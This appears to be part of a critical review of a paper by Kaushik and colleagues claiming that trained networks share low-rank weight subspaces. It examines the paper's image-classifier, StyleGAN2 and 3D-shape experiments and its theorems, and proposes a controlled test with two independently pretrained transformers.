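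The experiment shows that a 3 × 3 kernel in a trained image classifier is usually close to a mixture of one or two simple patterns. These patterns are similar across very different image collections, which fits earlier findings of recurring filters in such networks. But each rebuilt network still needs about two million coefficients of its own, as well as its 1 × 1 layers, and these contain nearly everything that distinguishes one network from another. Splitting the layers into kernels also avoids the permutation problem, because reordering channels only reorders the rows. The result can't show whether transformers share anything similar, because their matrices connect channels and have no spatial kernels. A useful control would replace the learned basis with fixed, untrained patterns, such as a uniform patch and a single central pixel.

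The second collection has the same limitation. It consists of 20 StyleGAN2 image generators, most of them apparently trained from scratch, for subjects such as faces, animals and maps. Kaushik and colleagues decomposed the 3 × 3 kernels in 9 of 13 layers, kept 90 percent of the variance and left the other layers unchanged. A standard score for image quality and variety hardly changed on average. Individual images changed more, with a similarity to the originals of about 20 decibels, or a typical error of 10 percent of the full brightness range.

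Only the third collection tests ordinary weight matrices. It contains 20 small networks, each trained from scratch to generate the points of one three-dimensional shape. The rebuilt networks kept 95 percent of the variance in 18 of 22 layers. The average distance between their outputs and the true shape rose from 0.051 to 0.087, with a standard deviation of 0.080, so some shapes probably came out much worse than others. Kaushik and colleagues say the basis for the pictured reconstructions included the target model, and they report no separate held-out score. Also, if the networks shared little, PCA would keep more directions to reach 95 percent, and the rebuilt networks would still work. This collection could be evidence against the permutation objection, but only with held-out targets and a count of the directions kept.

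Kaushik and colleagues suggest that these results are lower bounds, because the collections are small and score poorly on their suitability measure. This measure combines the number of models with the tail exponent α of the models' weights, which is a doubtful guide to quality. Before weak layers are filtered out, the nine ResNets score 0.018 and the StyleGAN2 generators 0.057. But the main collection of ViTs scores only 0.052, despite having more than 20 times as many models as the generators. The three-dimensional networks score highest, at 0.150. A low score is therefore not a good reason to discount the collections trained from scratch while trusting the fine-tuned ones.

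### What the theorems assume

The paper's main theorem concerns the functions that models compute. Each task has an ideal function, and a collection of tasks has an average operator whose eigenvalues show how much of the variation lies along each direction in a space of functions. The theorem limits the distance between the top k directions estimated from T trained models and the true ones:

distance ≤ (2/γ_k) × [3B² √(ln(2/δ)/T) + training error]

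Here γ_k is the gap between the k-th eigenvalue and the next, B is the largest size a task's function can have, and δ is the probability that the bound fails. The error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of models, so halving it requires four times as many models.

This result bounds the error in estimating the leading directions from a sample of models, regardless of how much of the variation those directions explain. It does not prove that a low-rank subspace exists, as Kaushik and colleagues state. If the eigenvalues decay slowly, most of each function lies outside the top k directions, even if the sample locates those directions precisely. If the k-th and next eigenvalues are equal, the gap between them is zero and the bound gives no guarantee.

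The bound is also too loose to be useful for the experiments. The eigenvalues add up to at most B², and the first 16 are each at least as large as the gap after them, so that gap is at most B²/16. With 500 models, perfect training and 95 percent confidence, the bound on the distance is then at least 8. The distance can never exceed 1, so the bound rules out no possible value. For 16 directions, it would fall below 1 only with about 34,000 models, even with the most favourable eigenvalues.

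The paper moves from functions to weights by treating each model as a linear function of its weights around a common starting point θ₀. Under this approximation, the covariance of the weights has the same non-zero eigenvalues as the covariance of the functions. The approximation is reasonable for light fine-tuning of one base model, but it does not cover networks that start from different random weights. The theory therefore fits the critics' description of the evidence better than the abstract's phrase about any initialisation.

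A second theorem does compare two networks trained independently on the same data distribution. It assumes that training aligns each layer's dominant weight directions with the leading directions of the layer's inputs. This assumption resembles the idea that the spectral decay of weights comes from activations, and Kaushik and colleagues say the assumption remains unproven for nonlinear networks in general.

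The theorem also assumes that if two networks have similar dominant directions in one layer, the inputs to their next layers have similar covariances. This conflicts with permutation symmetry. Suppose the second network is a copy of the first with its hidden units reordered. Both first layers receive the same data, so their dominant input directions are identical. The inputs to the second layers arrive in different orders, so their covariances differ. The assumption limits this difference to a constant times the difference between the dominant directions, which is zero, so no constant can satisfy it. The theorem could still hold for networks that have already been aligned.

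### The comparison that would decide it

The two explanations predict different results for a second base model. To compare them, one could pretrain two transformers of the same architecture from different random seeds, then fine-tune each on the same hundred or more tasks. Subtracting each base model's own weights from those of its fine-tuned versions would leave only the changes from fine-tuning. One could then build a basis from the first model's changes on some of the tasks and test it on new tasks in both models, after aligning the second model's hidden units, heads and coordinates with the first's.

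If the basis works for new tasks in the first model but not in the second, the shared directions are specific to the first base model. Engineers could still use them to store that model's fine-tunes compactly. If the basis works in both, architecture and training lead different models to the same directions of change, which is much closer to what Kaushik and colleagues claim. If it fails even in the first model, the tasks do not share a small subspace.

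The test needs two baselines, one with no shared directions and one with the same number of random directions. It also needs a check on the alignment, because a failed transfer could mean only that the two models' coordinates do not match. After alignment, weight changes from training on the same task should be similar in both models. If they aren't, either the alignment failed or the models solve the task differently, and the transfer result cannot show which.

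This would settle the claim for fine-tuning. Testing the claim about full weights would require a collection of transformers trained independently from scratch, with each target model left out when computing the aligned basis used to test it. Pretraining enough small transformers is feasible, but the alignment may be harder because it has to match many models to one another instead of two.
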